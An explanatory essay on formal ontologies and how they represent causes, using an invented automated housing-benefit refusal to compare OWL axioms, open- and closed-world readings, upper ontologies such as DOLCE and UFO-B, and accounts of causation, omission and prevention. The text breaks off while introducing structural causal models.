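# Formal ontologies that represent causes and values, and whether they make AI reasoning traceable

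## How a formal ontology differs from a taxonomy

A formal ontology is a machine-readable set of definitions and axioms (statements that its users accept as true) from which a program can draw conclusions. The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists and what kinds of things there are. Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed it in the 1980s to mean a description of some field of activity, written in a logical language, that different programs could share. Most ontologies cover kinds of things and how they relate. A smaller body of work tries to add what causes what, what people value and how they reason, partly in the hope that people could then follow how an AI system reached an answer. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what an ontology lets a program infer, which is easiest to see by comparing it with two simpler structures that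 are often also called ontologies.

A taxonomy is a hierarchy of kinds connected by a single relation, "is a kind of". A program can use it only to infer that a member of one kind also belongs to the broader kinds above it. If an animal is filed under "whale", the program can add that it is a mammal and a vertebrate. A knowledge graph is a store of facts, each in the form subject, relation, object, as in "Santiago, capital of, Chile". *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a long tutorial on the field, distinguishes simple statements like this from quantified statements such as "all capitals are cities". A graph of facts can hold any number of simple statements, but expressing quantified ones requires an ontology or a set of rules. A program needs these to conclude that Santiago is a city when nobody has entered that fact.

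People use the word "ontology" inconsistently. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, counts a bare hierarchy as the simplest kind of ontology. Richer ones add axioms that relate the kinds in other ways and narrow what the terms can mean. *Knowledge Graphs for the Life Sciences* (2023) describes a range within the life sciences, from data sources with no schema, through plain taxonomies such as the NCBI's list of organisms, to ontologies with full sets of axioms. The useful distinction is between hierarchies and ontologies with axioms, because the axioms let a program draw inferences that it could not draw from the hierarchy alone.

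An ontology describes individuals (this person, that letter), the classes they belong to, and the relations between them. Its axioms constrain how the classes and relations behave. The usual language for writing ontologies on the web is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Of the OWL axioms that Hogan and colleagues list, four types are common in everyday use. A subclass axiom places one class inside another. A domain axiom specifies the class of anything on the left of a relation, and a range axiom does the same for the right. A disjointness axiom states that two classes share no members.

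### A refused benefit claim

In an invented case, Mara Lind claims a housing benefit. A scoring program, scorer-4, rates her claim, and a policy, policy-7, sets the lowest score at which the office will pay. At 10:42 on 3 March, the program sends Mara a refusal, refusal-17, that no clerk has looked at.

As a taxonomy, the case might look like this:

```
Object
   Person
      Applicant
   Scoring program
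   Policy
Event
   Decision
      Refusal
      Award
```

Once someone files Mara under Applicant and refusal-17 under Refusal in a taxonomy, a program can report that refusal-17 is a decision and an event. The taxonomy cannot record that Mara received this refusal or that policy-7 was connected to it.

A knowledge graph can store such facts: "refusal-17, concerns, Mara"; "refusal-17, applies, policy-7"; "refusal-17, issued by, scorer-4"; "refusal-17, time, 10:42 on 3 March". But to a program, "concerns" and "applies" are only labels. The ontology adds axioms about them, and six are enough to start with.

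| | Type of axiom | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subclass | Every refusal is a decision | ∀x (Refusal(x) → Decision(x)) |
| 2 | Domain | Whatever applies something is a decision | ∀x∀y (applies(x, y) → Decision(x)) |
| 3 | Range | Whatever something applies is a policy | ∀x∀y (applies(x, y) → Policy(y)) |
| 4 | Range | Whatever something concerns is an applicant | ∀x∀y (concerns(x, y) → Applicant(y)) |
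| 5 | Disjointness | Nothing is both a policy and a scoring program | ∀x ¬(Policy(x) ∧ ScoringProgram(x)) |
| 6 | Existence | Every decision applies at least one policy | ∀x (Decision(x) → ∃y applies(x, y)) |

Suppose that the office's database never lists Mara as an applicant and holds only the triple "refusal-17, concerns, Mara". A reasoner, a program that computes what follows from the axioms and the recorded facts, derives from axiom 4 that she is an applicant. No taxonomy, however detailed, would yield this result, because it comes from the axiom about "concerns" and not from Mara's place in a tree.

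Suppose a clerk copying the record enters the program where the policy belongs: "refusal-17, applies, scorer-4". Axiom 3 implies that scorer-4 is a policy, but the database already lists it as a scoring program, and axiom 5 forbids anything from being both. The reasoner reports a contradiction and can list the two facts and two axioms that produce it (logicians call such a minimal set a justification). The taxonomy can't express the clerk's mistake at all, and the bare knowledge graph stores it like any other fact.

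The range axiom alone would not have caught this mistake, because in OWL it is a premise from which the reasoner draws conclusions. Without axiom 5, the reasoner would accept the clerk's entry and conclude that scorer-4 is both a scoring program and a policy. Programmers tend to read "the range of *applies* is Policy" as a type check, the way a compiler rejects text where a number should go, and *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) does compare the definitions in an ontology to type declarations.

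Both results follow from one definition. An interpretation is a way that the individuals, classes and relations might be, and a model of a graph is an interpretation in which all its facts and axioms hold. As Hogan and colleagues define it, graph G entails graph H if and only if every model of G is also a model of H. A contradictory graph has no models. Six axioms rule out little. In some of their models, Mara and scorer-4 are the same individual, because no axiom prevents a person from being a program and OWL allows two names for one thing. The ontology's author has to add an axiom to exclude this absurd result.

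Adding axioms can make automated reasoning harder. With all the OWL features that Hogan and colleagues describe, entailment is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can halt with the right answer on every input. Builders therefore use a reasoner that always halts but misses some conclusions, restrict the features an author may use, or accept that some queries never finish. Hogan and colleagues suggest restricting the features in fields such as medicine, where a missed conclusion can do harm. The same reasoning arguably applies to a benefits office.

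### When a fact is missing

Suppose next that the record is missing the triple linking refusal-17 to policy-7. OWL makes an open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so the reasoner reports no error. Refusal-17 is a refusal and therefore a decision (axiom 1), and every decision applies at least one policy (axiom 6), so the reasoner infers that refusal-17 applied some policy, but not which one. It would infer this with the triple present too, but the policy would then already be in the record.

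On a closed-world reading, as in classical databases, an unstated fact counts as false. Refusal-17 then applies no policy, and if the office treats axiom 6 as a requirement on its records, this record violates it. The W3C has a separate language for stating such requirements on graph data, called SHACL, which has been a W3C Recommendation since July 2017. *SHACL 1.2 Core* (W3C, 2026), a draft of the next version, presents it as a language for describing and validating graphs. *Shapes Constraint Language* (Bonino, 2022), a university lecture, lists the closed-world assumption among SHACL's basic features. A SHACL "shape" selects some individuals and sets conditions on them, for example that every refusal must have at least one "applies" link to a policy. A validator that checks refusal-17 against this shape returns an error.

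The office's choice of reading matters a lot to anybody contesting a decision. Under the open-world reading, axiom 6 implies that there is a policy behind every refusal, including one that a software fault sent out without any policy. Checking the data against the shape reveals the missing policy, but the result can depend on when the check runs. Hogan and colleagues point out that validation can run on a graph after inference has enlarged it. If the inference step adds a placeholder for the unnamed policy, the check may find the placeholder and pass.

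The closed-world reading also has risks. If Mara's file contains no record of a disability, a program that reads it this way concludes that she has none, and a record added a week later could overturn that conclusion. Under the open-world reading, additions never overturn what a reasoner has derived. Hogan and colleagues think the open world is the better default for large and incomplete data, and describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats chosen parts of the graph as complete. The office could reasonably declare its register of policies complete, but not its information about applicants' lives.

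OWL allows one thing to have several names, which has a similar effect. Suppose we add an axiom that each decision applies at most one policy, and the record links refusal-17 to both policy-7 and policy-12. Unless somebody has stated that the two policies differ, the reasoner concludes that they are the same policy, where most people would expect an error.

### Upper ontologies

The housing office in the next town may use "decision" for the letter it sends, not the act of deciding. A program that merges the two offices' records will then mix up documents with events. An upper ontology (also "top-level" or "foundational") is a set of very general classes and relations, such as object, event, time and part. People can place the terms of particular fields under these to reveal such mismatches. Guarino puts top-level ontologies above domain ontologies (here, housing benefit) and task ontologies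 (assessing claims), with application ontologies, such as one for Mara's office alone, at the bottom.

Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, present one of the best known, which has stayed stable for about twenty years. Its basic division is between endurants, which are wholly present whenever they are present at all (a person, a table), and perdurants, which unfold in time so that only a part is present at any moment (a tennis match). Participation connects them, and its first axiom reads:

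PC(x, y, t) → ED(x) ∧ PD(y) ∧ T(t)

If x participates in y at t, then x is an endurant, y is a perdurant and t is a time. Further axioms require that x and y are both present at t, and that every perdurant has at least one participant whenever it is present. A reasoner given "Mara participates in refusal-17 at 10:42 on 3 March" can derive that refusal-17 is a perdurant and that Mara existed at that moment. If the statement named the other office's letter instead of refusal-17, the reasoner could derive a contradiction, because a letter is an endurant, not a perdurant.

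The axioms also help a modeller notice distinctions that are easy to miss. If Mara had died on 1 March, the refusal of 3 March could still concern her, but she could not participate in it, so "concerns" and "participates in" have to be separate relations. The taxonomy above also wrongly lists Applicant as a kind of person, since Mara stops being an applicant when her claim ends but remains a person. Extensions of DOLCE treat "applicant" as a role that different people can take up and drop, and that depends on a context, here a claim.

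DOLCE's full axioms are in first-order modal logic (the logic of "all" and "some", plus "necessarily" and "possibly"), which is too expressive for a reasoner to handle in general. Its builders therefore publish partial translations and "lite" versions. Borgo and colleagues describe the full theory more as a resource for sorting out misunderstandings than as something to run. *Representation of behaviour change interventions and their evaluation* calls the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) the most widely adopted upper ontology in the sciences and names DOLCE and SUMO as alternatives.

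### Concepts or reality

The builders of DOLCE and BFO disagree about what an ontology describes. BFO's builders want an ontology to describe the world. Borgo and colleagues want DOLCE to make existing conceptualizations explicit, with categories that are shaped by language, human cognition and social practice and may change as those do.

The first view goes back to Gruber, who defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where a conceptualization is a simplified view of the world that somebody wants to represent for some purpose. For a knowledge-based system, Gruber adds, what exists is exactly what the system can represent. Gruber was addressing an engineering problem. Programs from different makers had to exchange queries and answers, so their makers had to agree on what the terms meant, whether or not the programs worked alike inside. *Constructing the Self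 Data Atlas ontology*, on the quality of life of children with learning disabilities, still uses this definition, adding "shared" before "conceptualization". The definition is also very broad, and in *Ontology Definition* Gruber acknowledges the complaint that it covers everything from glossaries to full logical theories.

Guarino tightened it. Let D be the things in question and W the set of possible states of affairs. A conceptual relation with n places is then a function from W to sets of n-tuples of members of D:

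ρ: W → 2^(Dⁿ)

On this account, "applies" means whatever determines the correct list of decisions and policies in any state the office might be in, not just the list it has today. An ontology is a set of axioms whose models come as close as possible to the intended ones, and Guarino acknowledges that the axioms usually allow some unintended models too. The model in which Mara is the scoring program is an example.

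Smith (2004), in *Beyond Concepts*, rejects the view that an ontology specifies somebody's conceptualization, because it is hard to see what could make one such ontology better than another when each is faithful to its own concepts. Smith argues that the general terms of a good ontology instead stand for universals, the real kinds that scientific laws are about. "A is a B" then requires that whatever is an A at any time must also be a B at that time because of a law. This rules out accidental truths such as "dog owned by me is a mammal weighing less than 200 kg", which the ordinary set-based reading allows. Smith also criticizes the semantic network of the Unified Medical Language System, a large American medical vocabulary, which contained links such as "Vitamin causes Injury or Poisoning" and "Fungus location of Vitamin". Smith blames these links on modellers who attended to words and ideas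 instead of actual fungi and vitamins. That diagnosis is debatable, since a follower of Gruber could call the same links badly defined and improve the definitions without appealing to universals.

*Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* notes that realists and their critics both accept a mind-independent world but disagree about whether the *categories* are mind-independent too. The paper also argues that basing ontologies on reality, where "reality" means experimental or observational data, is a truism and so cannot supply a method for building them. Kassel (2025), in *Fundamental choices in Epistemic Foundational Ontology*, objects that realism asks people to believe in a single entity wholly present in countless things, that many philosophers of biology have given up fixed essences, and that realism leaves no room for fictional beings. Kassel proposes that the categories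 of an ontology stand for general objects of thought. On this account, people can share these objects because their conceptions are similar, and naming, pointing and schooling keep them similar.

The dispute does change what modellers write. *Proposed actions are no actions* follows the realist rule that every class needs real-world individuals to justify it, and separates real things from pieces of information about them. Under that rule, a refusal that scorer-4 drafted but never sent is a piece of information rather than an unusual kind of refusal, so it belongs in another part of the ontology.

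For Mara's case, Smith's position is milder than the slogans suggest. Smith's thesis covers ontologies for the natural sciences, and *Beyond Concepts* grants that law and public administration deal with products of human convention, which are in some sense merely conceptual. Refusals and policies are such products. They exist because people and institutions recognise them, so agreement among officials can settle what counts as a refusal, and the test of axioms 1 to 6 is whether they match the regulations and what the office does. Gruber's account fits refusals and policies well enough. But Mara is not a convention, and neither is the electronic process by which scorer-4 turned her file into a number, so agreement among officials cannot settle why the score was low.

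### What the six axioms leave open

Given all four triples, a reasoner can derive that refusal-17 is a decision, that policy-7 is a policy and that Mara is an applicant, but not why the office refused her claim. Mara's circumstances may really have put her below the minimum score. Scorer-4 may have read her monthly income as a weekly one. Or a fault at 10:42 may have sent a refusal to everybody in the queue, with the letter template filling in "policy-7" as it always does. In each case the record would contain the same four triples, and they would be consistent with the six axioms. An entailed conclusion must hold in every model of the graph, and no single explanation of the refusal does.

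The reasoner also cannot derive whether the refusal was right. Policy-7 may be lawful and fair, or it may deny help to people who are entitled to it under the housing statute. The records would be identical in both cases, because no axiom connects a refusal to what an applicant is entitled to.

The word "applies" partly obscures this, because a human reader takes it to mean that the policy governed the outcome. If "R2" replaced it throughout, the reasoner would still draw the same inferences in this case, because it works from the axioms and not the English. Similarly, a new relation named "caused by" or "justified by" would let somebody store a claim, but a reasoner could do almost nothing with it until somebody also wrote axioms for what causing or justifying involves.

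## What a causal relation in an ontology connects

Suppose the office adds the triple "scoring-17, causes, refusal-17" to Mara's record. Scoring-17 is the event at 10:41 in which scorer-4 gave her claim 41 points, and policy-7 sets the minimum at 50. By itself, "causes" is only a label, but three further axioms let a reasoner draw inferences from it.

| | Type of axiom | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|---|
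| 7 | Domain and range | Only events cause things, and they cause only events | ∀x∀y (causes(x, y) → Event(x) ∧ Event(y)) |
| 8 | Asymmetry | If x causes y, then y does not cause x | ∀x∀y (causes(x, y) → ¬causes(y, x)) |
| 9 | Transitivity | If x causes y and y causes z, then x causes z | ∀x∀y∀z (causes(x, y) ∧ causes(y, z) → causes(x, z)) |

If another axiom makes policies and events disjoint, a reasoner can now reject the entry "policy-7, causes, refusal-17". It can also reject a record in which the refusal causes the score. If somebody adds that a data-entry error caused scoring-17, the reasoner infers that the error caused the refusal.

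The relation "is earlier than" also satisfies all three axioms. Guizzardi, Wagner and colleagues note in *Towards Ontological Foundations for the Conceptual Modeling of Events* that causality, temporal order and the relation of part to whole are all partial orders. An office that replaced "causes" with "is earlier than" throughout its records would get the same inferences, so axioms 7 to 9 can't make the relation causal. Builders of upper ontologies have therefore tried to tie causing to something else that the ontology describes, but they disagree about what.

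### Laws and single cases

*Causality and Causation in DOLCE* (Lehmann, Borgo and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "causality", a law-like relation between types of event, from "causation", the actual relation between two individual events. The two words are easy to confuse, and Toyoshima, in *Representing Causation*, prefers "type-level" and "token-level" causation. For example, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a type-level claim, while "Mary's smoking caused her lung cancer" is a token-level one.

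Lehmann and colleagues define both token and type causal relations through dependences between changes in qualities, and apply the theory to a broken window. A quality is a feature of one particular thing, such as a stone's location or a pane's shape. When a stone breaks a window, the token claim is that this change in the pane's shape depended on this change in the stone's location. The type claim is that changes of the one kind depend in a law-like way on changes of the other, which isn't enough to establish the token claim. If two people throw stones and the faster stone gets there first, both throws fall under the same law, but only the faster stone broke the glass.

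Mara's refusal could have the same structure. Suppose it is a law of the office's system that scores below 50 lead to refusals. Mara scored 41, and a refusal followed. But if a fault at 10:42 sent refusals to everybody in the queue before any program had compared her score with the minimum, her score did not cause refusal-17. An official who explains the letter by citing the rule and the score is making a type claim, but Mara asked for a token claim about what caused this particular refusal.

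### Events, states and processes

People cite different kinds of things as causes. Galton (2012), in *States, Processes, and Events, and the Ontology of Causal Relations*, gives three ways to explain a road accident: the lorry driver caused it, the driver's sudden braking caused it, or it happened because traffic was heavy and the road icy when the driver braked. Galton follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in accepting only the braking as a cause. He treats the ice and the traffic as states, which he counts as background conditions.

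Suppose that a state causes an event at time t. Galton argues that if the state already held before t, it should have produced the event sooner, unless something relevant changed at t, in which case that change is the cause. If the state began to hold only at t, the cause is its beginning, which is an event.

States still need a connection to events, so Galton adds further relations. A freezing event *initiates* the icy state of the road, the icy state *allows* the braking to cause the accident, and a thaw later *terminates* the icy state. Initiating and terminating are closer to logical relations than to causal ones. Galton gives processes their own relation because a gardener's pushing and a barrow's moving happen together, and dividing them into ever shorter cause-effect pairs never reaches a natural unit. In Galton's terms, the pushing *perpetuates* the moving. A boiler that is on *maintains*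 the water at 50°C. The right relation can also depend on the level of detail. Each hammer blow causes a nail to go in a bit further, while the hammering as a whole perpetuates the nail's going in. Galton offers these relations as ingredients for a theory of causation rather than a finished theory.

### Triggers and dispositions

In the Basic Formal Ontology, a disposition is a property that a thing can have without ever showing it, as a glass can be fragile and never break. Toyoshima uses dispositions to explain token causation. A match has a disposition to burn, which rests on its molecular structure. Striking the match causes the fire because the striking triggers this disposition and the fire realises it. Oxygen is a background condition, and Toyoshima identifies background conditions with the states that "allow" in Galton's sense.

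This explanation begins with cases in which the outcome is certain once the conditions are met. To cover an uncertain outcome such as a coin toss, Toyoshima adds dispositions that a process can trigger without realising them. The causal relation is asymmetric, but Toyoshima leaves transitivity open because philosophers dispute it, so a modeller who follows this account needs further argument to adopt axiom 9.

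Explaining refusal-17 by the mailing system's disposition to refuse low scores is somewhat informative, though it may sound empty, because a disposition must have a basis in the thing that has it. Here the basis would be particular lines of code and settings, which somebody could look up.

UFO-B, the part of the Unified Foundational Ontology that deals with events, combines dispositions with situations. A situation is a configuration of part of the world at one moment. A situation *triggers* an event that begins at that moment, and an event *brings about* a situation at the moment it ends. Guizzardi and colleagues then define direct causation:

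directlyCauses(e, e′) ↔ ∃s (bringsAbout(e, s) ∧ triggers(s, e′))

In UFO-B, event e causes event e″ if e directly causes e″ or is linked to it by a chain of direct causes. In the paper's example, from a 1964 football match, Pelé's penalty kick causes Pelé's goal. Objects never cause events, although an event can manifest an object's disposition, so "scorer-4 caused the refusal" has to be restated as a claim about something scorer-4 did.

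Because each situation belongs to one moment, a direct cause must end exactly when its effect begins. Scoring-17 ended at 10:41 and refusal-17 began at 10:42, so a modeller has to find an event to fill the minute between them, such as the claim's wait in the mailing queue.

The definition also leaves unclear how much a situation contains. The situation that triggers an event has to contain every necessary and sufficient condition for it, presumably including the fact that policy-7 was in force. But scoring-17 didn't put policy-7 in force. If the situation that an event brings about contains only that event's effects, it will seldom be the situation that triggers the next event, so few events will directly cause others. If it contains everything true at that moment, any event that ended at 10:42 directly caused the refusal. Guizzardi and colleagues mention that situations can have other situations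 as parts, which might solve this, but they leave the details to a fuller theory.

### An omission: nobody checked the file

Suppose scorer-4 read Mara's monthly income as weekly, and no clerk opened the file. A clerk who opened it would have noticed the error. Was the failure to open the file a cause of the refusal?

On the DOLCE and UFO-B accounts, the failure to check the file can't be a cause, because only events cause events and no event of checking took place. Toyoshima's dispositional account has the same problem, since a trigger has to be a process. Each can represent the failure only indirectly. The simplest way is to use Galton's relations and say that the file was in an unchecked state, which allowed the scoring to cause the refusal. A modeller could equally put "unchecked" into a UFO-B situation, treat it as a background condition of a disposition, or build it into a DOLCE law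 about what happens to unchecked files. All of these assume that being unchecked is a real state of the file, and none records that somebody failed to check it.

Toyoshima's doctoral dissertation, *Causation in ontology engineering* (2019), instead tries to keep the omission itself. A diet without vitamin C leads to scurvy indirectly, by *maintaining* a lack of the vitamin in the body, which is a precondition for the disease. In the same way, the clerks' failure to check maintained the uncorrected score. But this makes an omission a non-actual event that somehow performs a function, in a theory that otherwise admits only what actually happens.

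The mayor did not check the file either, nor did people with no connection to it, so there must be a reason to count only the clerks' omission as a cause. Toyoshima makes every causal claim relative to a context, and a suitable context could single out the clerks. But the obvious reason for choosing that context is that checking the file was their job, which is a norm that no causal axiom supplies.

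OWL's open-world assumption adds a practical difficulty, because a reasoner will not infer that nobody checked the file just because no check is recorded. OWL has negation, so an author can state that no event checks the file, but someone has to know this and enter it.

### A prevention: the letter that never went out

Suppose a clerk spots the fault and halts the mailing queue just before it sends a refusal to another applicant, Tomas. The clerk prevented a refusal, but because that refusal never happened, there is no refusal-18 to put on the right-hand side of "prevents".

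Galton discusses a signalman whose timely action prevents a train crash, and finds that the natural analyses fail. "The signalman's action prevents the crash" refers to an event that never happened, and "the signalman's action causes the train not to crash" names an effect that is not an event. Galton offers an alternative that mentions neither prevention nor a crash. In this account, the action initiates a state that allows the trains to pass by, and their passing implies that no crash occurs. The account is accurate, but it loses the reason for praising the signalman. Galton concludes that describing prevention requires referring to types of event, not just individual events.

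Type causation in the DOLCE account supplies part of what Galton asks for, because it can state the law under which Tomas's score would have led to a refusal. Dispositions may do better, because a disposition exists whether or not anything realises it. The mailing system was disposed to refuse Tomas, and the clerk removed a background condition by halting the queue. To describe the case this way, the modeller must know what the system would have done, but needs to refer only to things that exist.

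UFO-B also has dispositions, but it cannot include the missing refusal. Each event in UFO-B needs a triggering situation that obtains when the event begins, so UFO-B includes only events that actually happen.

Toyoshima's dissertation again uses contexts to handle such cases. One occurrence *prevents* another if it brings about something incompatible with it in the context. If a clerk awards Tomas's claim by hand, the award prevents the claim from having the status "refused", given that each claim has one outcome. Halting the queue *disallows* the refusal instead, because it removes a state that the refusal needs. These definitions match ordinary usage well by letting a variable range over occurrences that never occur. Toyoshima accepts that such negative relations are ways of speaking about the world and not extra links in it.

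Linking an action to the type of event it prevented can produce a false inference in OWL. *Representing a Reference Foundational Ontology of Events in SROIQ*, by Benevides, Bourguet and colleagues, translates UFO-B into the logic behind OWL 2 DL, the version of OWL in which reasoning always terminates. The translation represents types as individuals, so an ontology author could link the clerk's action to the type "refusal of Tomas's claim". But it also requires every type to have at least one instance, so the reasoner would infer from the record of a successful prevention that the refusal took place.

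### A standing condition: the minimum score

Policy-7's minimum of 50 had been in force since January. Without it, a score of 41 would not have led to a refusal. But by Galton's argument, if the minimum were enough to cause the refusal, the refusal should have come in January. Only the score changed on 3 March, so the scoring is the cause, and the minimum allowed it to have its effect.

Toyoshima's dissertation argues, against Galton, that states can be causes, and gives the example of a blood clot. The narrowness of a blocked vessel brings about low blood flow, which brings about a shortage of oxygen, whether or not the clot is still growing. This conflicts with Galton's view less than it seems to, because he argues that a state can't cause an *event* at a particular time, whereas here one state keeps another in being, which is close to what he means by "maintains". The minimum score is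 a state and the refusal is an event, so the blood clot example gives no reason to count the minimum score as a cause.

The dispositional account is less firm, because Toyoshima accepts in *Representing Causation* that people distinguish a trigger from a background condition largely on pragmatic grounds. The office takes the policy for granted and cites Mara's score, while a campaigner who thinks 50 is too high could take the scores for granted and cite the policy. They could agree on every fact about the mailing system and still disagree about which is the trigger and which is the background condition. UFO-B puts the minimum score in the triggering situation with every other condition, so nothing marks it as a standing condition unless somebody also records when it began. In the DOLCE account, the minimum score can't be a cause because it isn't an event, but it can be part of the law that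 connects low scores to refusals.

"Allows" is also awkward to store because it involves three things, a state and the two events it allows to be cause and effect, and an OWL relation connects only two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists the number of things that a causal relation connects as an open question. An author can create an individual, say causing-17, and use separate relations to attach the cause, the effect and the condition to it. The reasoner then needs new axioms about causing-17, since those about "causes" do not apply to it.

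### What OWL leaves out

The most basic loss concerns axioms 8 and 9. OWL 2 DL does not allow a relation to be both asymmetric and transitive, because unrestricted combinations of such axioms can make reasoning undecidable. It also does not allow a relation to be asymmetric if it is derived by chaining other relations, as UFO-B derives direct causation from "brings about" and "triggers". The same restriction would apply to the dispositional account if an author defined "causes" by chaining "triggers" and "realises".

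Benevides and colleagues found that there are 12,288 ways to cut UFO-B down to fit without dropping more axioms than necessary. There are four options for the causal axioms.

| Axioms given up | What a reasoner can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes count as causes; transitivity of "causes"; asymmetry of "directly causes" | Derive direct causes from situations | Build chains of causes |
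| Derivation of direct causes from situations; transitivity of "causes" | Reject two events that each cause the other | Derive direct causes or build chains |
| Derivation of direct causes from situations; asymmetry of "causes" | Build chains from direct causes that people enter | Derive direct causes, or reject longer loops |
| Both asymmetry axioms | Derive direct causes and build chains | Reject any loop |

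For an office that wants to trace decisions, the last option is probably the best, since a separate program can search the finished graph for loops. But two other losses affect all 12,288 versions. First, OWL can express only half of the definition of direct causation. A reasoner can infer the causal link from a connecting situation, but if a clerk enters "scoring-17, directly causes, refusal-17", it can't infer that any situation connects the two. Second, the axioms that tie triggering to time are lost, so if the record dates the scoring to 11:15, more than half an hour after the refusal it supposedly caused, the reasoner won't detect the error.

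Benevides and colleagues tested their OWL versions against sample models they had generated from the full theory, and found no inconsistencies. This is good evidence that the versions do not exclude states of affairs that UFO-B permits. The tests did not cover the many states of affairs that the versions permit but UFO-B excludes.

Some of the trouble is in the full theory. In UFO-B, a situation triggers a simple event exactly when it activates a disposition that the event manifests, and each event has only one triggering situation. Suppose the mailing system has a single disposition to refuse low scores, which it manifests in refusal-17 in the morning and in a refusal to a third applicant, Ewa, that afternoon. Mara's situation activated the disposition and Ewa's refusal manifests it, so Mara's situation triggered Ewa's refusal. Ewa's refusal then has two triggering situations at different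 times, which contradicts the theory's rule that each event has only one. OWL does not allow both axioms in the same ontology, so an author who keeps the rule about dispositions gets the false conclusion without a contradiction. Giving the system a new disposition for every applicant would avoid this, but Toyoshima reports that critics have attacked an earlier theory for multiplying dispositions arbitrarily.

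The DOLCE account also loses content in its OWL version. In *An ontology of physical causation as a basis for assessing causation*, Lehmann and Gangemi want to help computers attribute legal responsibility, which they analyse together with "causation in fact", the question of whether conduct actually produced a harm. Their OWL version includes only some physical aspects of causation in fact, and Mara's lawyer would most want to argue about other aspects.

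### "The low score caused the refusal"

Whether this sentence is true can depend on how the office connected its programs. Suppose first that scorer-4 itself starts the mailing program whenever a score falls below the minimum. The scoring is then an event that leads directly to the refusal, and all four accounts can count it as a cause.

Now suppose that scorer-4 only writes the score into the file, and that the mailing program checks the files every few minutes and refuses any claim that scored below 50. On Galton's account, the scoring initiated a state, the low score in the file, which allowed the 10:42 mailing run to cause the refusal. The low score did not itself cause the refusal. On Toyoshima's dispositional account, the mailing run is most naturally the trigger and the score a background condition. In UFO-B, the scoring is still a cause, through a chain, once the modeller has filled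 in the missing minute between the scoring and the mailing run. It is probably a cause on the DOLCE account too, since a change in the file depended on a change in the score.

Nobody in this example disagrees about what the programs did, so an office that relied on Galton's definitions to publish "the score did not cause the refusal" would mislead most readers. It is safer to store the scoring, the low score in the file, the minimum in force since January and the mailing run as separate items. Readers can then see what depended on what, whichever item they call the cause.

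A record can satisfy every axiom in this section and still name the wrong cause. If the fault at 10:42 triggered the letter, a clerk could nevertheless enter the mailing run and the low score as its origin. To find the actual cause, somebody would have to consult the logs or ask what the system would have sent had Mara scored 60. Researchers study such counterfactual questions with structural causal models, which use equations to state how each variable depends on its causes.

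## From causal links to answers about interventions

Stored causal links let a program propose explanations even without equations. *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation* (Besnard, Cordier and Moinard, 2008) describes a system that derives statements of the form "α explains β". It derives them from causal statements, such as "flu causes fever", and a taxonomy in which, for example, a temperature of 39 is a fever. The causal statements are type claims and must hold without exception, so "flu causes fever" implies that everybody with flu has a fever. The system therefore cannot express "smoking causes cancer", because some smokers never get cancer. It chains explanations but does not assume that "causes" is transitive.

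An explanation in this system is tentative. The system can propose flu as long as the recorded facts don't rule it out, without establishing that the patient has it. Each derived statement comes with the conditions that must be possible for it to hold. For example, flu explains a temperature of 39 provided that flu and that temperature are possible together. Unlike an OWL inference, the explanation no longer holds if a test later rules out flu. The system has four main patterns.

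| Pattern | Rule | A safe use | A doubtful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | If α causes β, then α explains β | Flu explains a fever | The fever comes from an infected wound, but nobody has ruled out flu |
| Upward | If α causes β, and β is a γ, then α explains γ | An alarm makes a bell sound, so it explains a noise | The noise was a fog-horn, but nobody has recorded this |
| Downward | If α causes β, and γ is a β, then α explains γ | Flu explains a temperature of 39 | A slipping flywheel causes a step in a vibration signal, so it explains a sharp step, though it may only ever produce moderate ones |
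| Transitivity | If α explains β, and β explains γ, then α explains γ | Sunshine makes someone happy and happiness makes them sing, so sunshine explains the singing | An incomplete record causes a low score and a score under 25 causes a fraud check, so an incomplete record explains a fraud check on someone who in fact scored 34 |

In all the doubtful uses, the system keeps an explanation because nobody has entered the fact that would rule it out. In Besnard and colleagues' fog-horn example, the facts do include that people heard a fog-horn and not a bell, so the system drops the alarm as an explanation.

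The system also blocks some tempting inferences. It can go down the taxonomy and then up, but not up and then down. If an alarm causes a warning signal, and a loud bell is both a warning signal and a loud noise, the system infers that the alarm explains a loud noise. But if a low score causes a refusal, and refusals and awards are both decisions, it doesn't infer that the low score explains an award. It also doesn't extend explanations through ordinary implication. In the paper's example, rain makes somebody growl, and only a living person growls, but rain doesn't explain why that person is alive.

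Besnard and colleagues implemented most of this as a logic program. It took under a second to find all four minimal explanations for one effect in an abstract theory. The user has to choose between explanations. If Mara's office stores both "an incomplete employment record causes a refusal" and "a mailing fault causes a refusal", the program returns both as explanations for refusal-17 until somebody rules one out. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show whether anything would have changed if Mara had sent in her record.

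### Equations in place of links

A structural causal model can answer Mara's question because it states how much each cause contributes. In the definition that Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the model has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Suppose that scorer-4 and the mailing program work like this:

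S := 30 + 25R + U

L := 1 if S < 50, otherwise 0

S is the score. R is 1 if the applicant's employment record is complete and 0 if it isn't. The model does not specify why some records are incomplete. U is the net effect of the rest of the file, including any misread income. It is a whole number from −15 to 15. L is 1 if the office sends a refusal.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant. This differs from observing the same value. A clerk who reads that an applicant scored 62 can conclude that the record is complete, because nobody with an incomplete record can score above 45. If the clerk types 62 over a score of 41, the equation for the score becomes S := 62. The applicant gets the money, but the record is still incomplete. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) gives the example that seeing somebody carry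 matches suggests that they smoke, but handing them matches won't make them a smoker.

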